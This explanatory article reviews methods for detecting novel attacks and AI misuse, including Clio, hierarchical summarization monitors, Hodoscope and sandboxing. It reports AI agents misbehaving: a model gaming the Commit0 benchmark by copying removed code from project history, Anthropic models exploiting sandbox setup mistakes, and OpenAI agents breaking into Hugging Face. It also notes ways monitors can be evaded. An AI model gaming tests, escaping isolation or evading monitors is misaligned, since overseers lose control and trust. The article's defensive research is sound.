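Zaro's best result on network traffic was detecting an average of 76% of attacks from unseen families. Progress would mean beating that average on several networks, with at most a tenth as many false alarms. The detection rate for the family that is hardest to detect matters too, since an attacker can choose whichever method works. A detector for AI agents would have to catch a type of attack missing from its training data, in tasks that are also new to it.

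### Sharing records of incidents

A company may already know about an attack that others have not yet seen. In July 2026, Hugging Face announced an intrusion into its systems four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. A shared record of the attackers' addresses and the stolen credentials might have helped OpenAI link its agents to the intrusion sooner.

Security teams already share such traces, but the volume is a problem. Dietrich and colleagues report 100,000 to 200,000 shared events a day, with many duplicates because several teams may be investigating the same attack. Even people struggle to merge these records consistently. The Dagstuhl group thought AI could help with merging, but saw little potential for it to judge the records' quality. This gap is serious because an attacker could submit false records to make other organisations block harmless traffic.

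A list of file names or addresses soon goes out of date, as the renamed freepics.exe showed. A more useful record would include the order and time of the attacker's actions, the original logs, which detectors raised an alarm, and how someone eventually noticed the attack. Researchers could then train a detector on records up to a certain date and test it on later ones. They would also need records of harmless activity from the same systems to count false alarms.

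Records have a bias that more sharing won't remove, since they include only attacks that somebody noticed. But if two sources find attacks independently, their overlap gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Biologists use the same method to count animals. If the sources find n₁ and n₂ attacks, and m attacks appear in both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose a company's monitors find 40 attacks, outside reports reveal 30, and 12 appear in both. The estimated total is 100. The two sources together found 58 different attacks, so about 42 went unnoticed. The true number is probably higher, because a stealthy attack is likely to escape both sources, which makes the overlap misleadingly large.

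Riggs and colleagues describe requests for information-sharing, which are evidence of demand but not of how much sharing would improve detection. A good measure would be how soon other organisations can detect an attack after its first victim discovers it. A trial could give only some organisations access to the shared records and compare these times between the two groups. It could also count the false alarms the records cause.

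### Detecting effects instead of methods

Attackers have many ways into a system but fewer goals once inside. Rimmer and colleagues give the example of skilled intruders who spend months inside a network to steal valuable data. The break-in may use an unknown software flaw and leave little to detect, but the intruders still have to send the data out, and the transfer may be visible in outbound traffic.

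A detector can limit how fast data leaks even when it raises no alarm, if the attacker can't compress the data or send it another way. For example, if a server holds 50 gigabytes of customer records and the detector raises an alarm when the server sends more than one gigabyte above its normal daily amount, an intruder needs at least 50 days to take all the records without raising an alarm, even with a new method of entry.

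The same limit would not stop an intruder from sending out a stolen password, which fits in one short message, or from deleting the records. Defenders therefore have to decide which effects matter and find a way to measure each, and they can still miss an effect nobody thought of.

Researchers have tried several forms of this approach. Active monitoring of jailbreaks, for example, tests what a prompt makes a model do and ignores how the prompt is worded. The Dagstuhl group also saw high potential in using AI to search for the sequence of steps that many different attacks share. They expected this to take a lot of research, because a detector has to connect events that may be far apart in time.

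The main drawback of effect-based detection is that an effect may become visible only after the harm is done. Tests should therefore measure how far each attack got before the alarm, as well as the detection rate. Brown and colleagues measured this and found that their monitor caught distributed attacks up to about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor. A stronger test would use only attacks that enter a system in unfamiliar ways and count how many are stopped before they cause irreversible harm, at a fixed false positive rate.

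### Finding misuse nobody was looking for

Before anyone can write a rule against a new kind of misuse, somebody has to discover it. AI companies have far too many conversations for people to read, so Anthropic built a system that groups them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted.
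2. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar lists. An algorithm then sorts the summaries into groups around shared averages.
3. A language model reads samples from each group and gives it a title and a description.
4. The system arranges the groups into broader categories, and an analyst explores them on a map that can show, for instance, which groups are growing.

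In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Neither figure measures what share of misuse Clio finds.

The best evidence for that purpose comes from real cases. In one large group of requests, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to generate sexual role-play. Anthropic also ran Clio after it released a model that could operate a computer, and before the 2024 US elections, when it expected unforeseen problems.

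Clio can also reveal mistakes in existing detectors. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rate how worrying each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged it. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, analysts found that the classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

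Clio is unsuitable for detecting some of the most dangerous attacks because a single case of extreme misuse may never form a group. Grouping also poses a privacy risk. For general research, Clio discards groups with few users. Safety investigators turn this protection off to trace misuse to accounts, but only a few staff can view the results. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how private information can be extracted even from Clio's protected summaries.

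Anthropic's second method examines individual users more closely. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how a language model summarises each interaction, then reads hundreds of one user's summaries together. This can reveal harm that a single interaction wouldn't, such as advertising fraud carried out through thousands of clicks on a website button. The model has a list of known harms and an instruction to report other obvious ones. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, a harm that wasn't on the list.

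Staff judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. But a summary can leave out the one detail that reveals an attack, and those percentages don't measure how often that happens in real misuse.

### Comparing groups of agents

Grouping still leaves an analyst with thousands of groups to consider. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, narrow the search by looking for actions that are common in one set of agents and rare in others. Their tool summarises each action and places similar actions near each other on a map. At every point p, it computes

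Δ(p) = f(p) − average of the other groups' densities at p

where f(p) is the density of actions from the group under review. If this density is 6 near some kind of action and two other groups have densities of 1 and 3, Δ is 4. A person then examines actions where Δ is high. The tool itself doesn't decide whether they are misuse.

This uncovered a previously unknown loophole in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that the test's designers have removed. The model MiniMax-M2.5 stood out for searching the project's history, where it could copy the original code. After the designers closed the loophole, its score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models also lost points. MiniMax-M2.5 took 376 seconds before the change and 1,404 after it, so its unusual speed might have revealed the shortcut.

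Asking a language model to judge the agents' behaviour might not have helped. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action, a search from another coding test, the model called it "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after reading a report about the search.

The comparison saved reviewers a lot of work. This is the average number of actions a person would examine before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehaviour:

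| Test | With Hodoscope | In random order |
|---|---:|---:|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

The loopholes in the last two tests were already known. The counts also start from the group of agents that misbehaved, so they leave out the work of choosing which group to examine. If every group misbehaves equally often, Δ is close to zero and the method has nothing to highlight. An attacker might exploit this by making malicious agents act like the ordinary ones used for comparison.

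### Turning a discovery into a rule

A discovery protects other users only once a detector can use it. Zhong and colleagues added descriptions of the behaviour they found to language-model judges' instructions, which raised the AUROC of weaker judges by up to 6.5 percentage points. This is promising, but a test at a fixed false positive rate would be more informative.

The Dagstuhl group suggested having one language model write a detection rule and another check it, with a person supervising. In a talk at the same seminar, security researcher Konrad Rieck used small examples of AI-written rules to show the idea's promise and its weaknesses, including invented facts and poor reasoning. Language models have improved since 2023, but a bad rule can still block thousands of harmless users, so each rule needs testing on harmless activity before it is used.

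Brown and colleagues' monitor shortens the process further by grouping requests as they arrive. It scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. If a group collects enough suspicious requests, a language model reads several of them together and decides whether to refuse the latest one. About 99% of requests pass with almost no added delay, because the model rarely reviews a group.

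In a test with 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation, this monitor caught 65.8% of attack campaigns, while the best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false positive rate of 1.47%. With only ten harmless conversations per attack conversation, this monitor caught 81–87%, with a false positive rate of 2.4–3.1%. Its advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and it would have to raise far fewer false alarms before a large company could let it refuse requests by itself.

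The value of a faster response depends on how long attackers keep using the same method. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts a day for ten days, then changes method. A perfect rule that takes five days to write stops 500 of the 1,000 attempts, while one that takes a day stops 900. If the attacker changes method every day, neither rule stops any attempts. Researchers could measure this by replaying real attacks in their original order and counting how many succeed before a new rule takes effect. Progress would mean that fewer attacks succeed, including the next variant of each, without more false alarms.

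### Limiting what an attack can do

Producing detection rules faster still leaves the first victims of a new attack unprotected. An alternative is to assume that some attacks will go undetected and limit what they can do. Rimmer and colleagues describe a version called zero trust, in which no user is trusted by default and even verified users get only the access they need for a particular task. Isolation also limits attacks by keeping a program in a sandbox, a closed environment separate from other systems.

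Unlike a detector, a restriction can block an attack without identifying it. If an office agent can email only colleagues, it can't email a stolen file straight to an outsider, whether the attacker's method is old or new. The rarity of attacks doesn't matter either, because the restriction applies to every message in the same way.

But the same agent can't answer a new customer. An agent without internet access can't look up current information, and one that needs approval for each payment saves less time. People who have to approve hundreds of harmless requests may also stop reading them. Safeguards can delay developers' work too. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a new classifier to monitor them.

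Restrictions also fail. Anthropic found that its models had exploited mistakes in how staff set up sandboxes, although none of this compromised outside systems. It has since moved high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and now has unreleased models try to break out so it can fix weaknesses. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to be isolated. Some permissions are dangerous however carefully an organisation grants them. For example, an agent that pays invoices must be able to move money.

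At Dagstuhl, the security researcher Hervé Debar defended monitoring on the grounds that prevention always leaves gaps, much the same reason that led to the first intrusion detectors. This is a good argument for using both prevention and monitoring. If restrictions stop 95% of attacks and a detector independently catches 40% of the rest, only 3% get through undetected. The real figure may be higher, because an attacker who escapes a sandbox might also be able to switch off its logs.

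Restricting what an agent can do can also make detection easier. An agent with access to three tools has a much narrower range of normal behaviour than one with access to a whole computer, so a detector has fewer kinds of harmless behaviour to learn. Blocked actions are also useful evidence. If an agent that normally emails six colleagues tries to contact an unknown server, the attempt fails and an analyst still learns about it.
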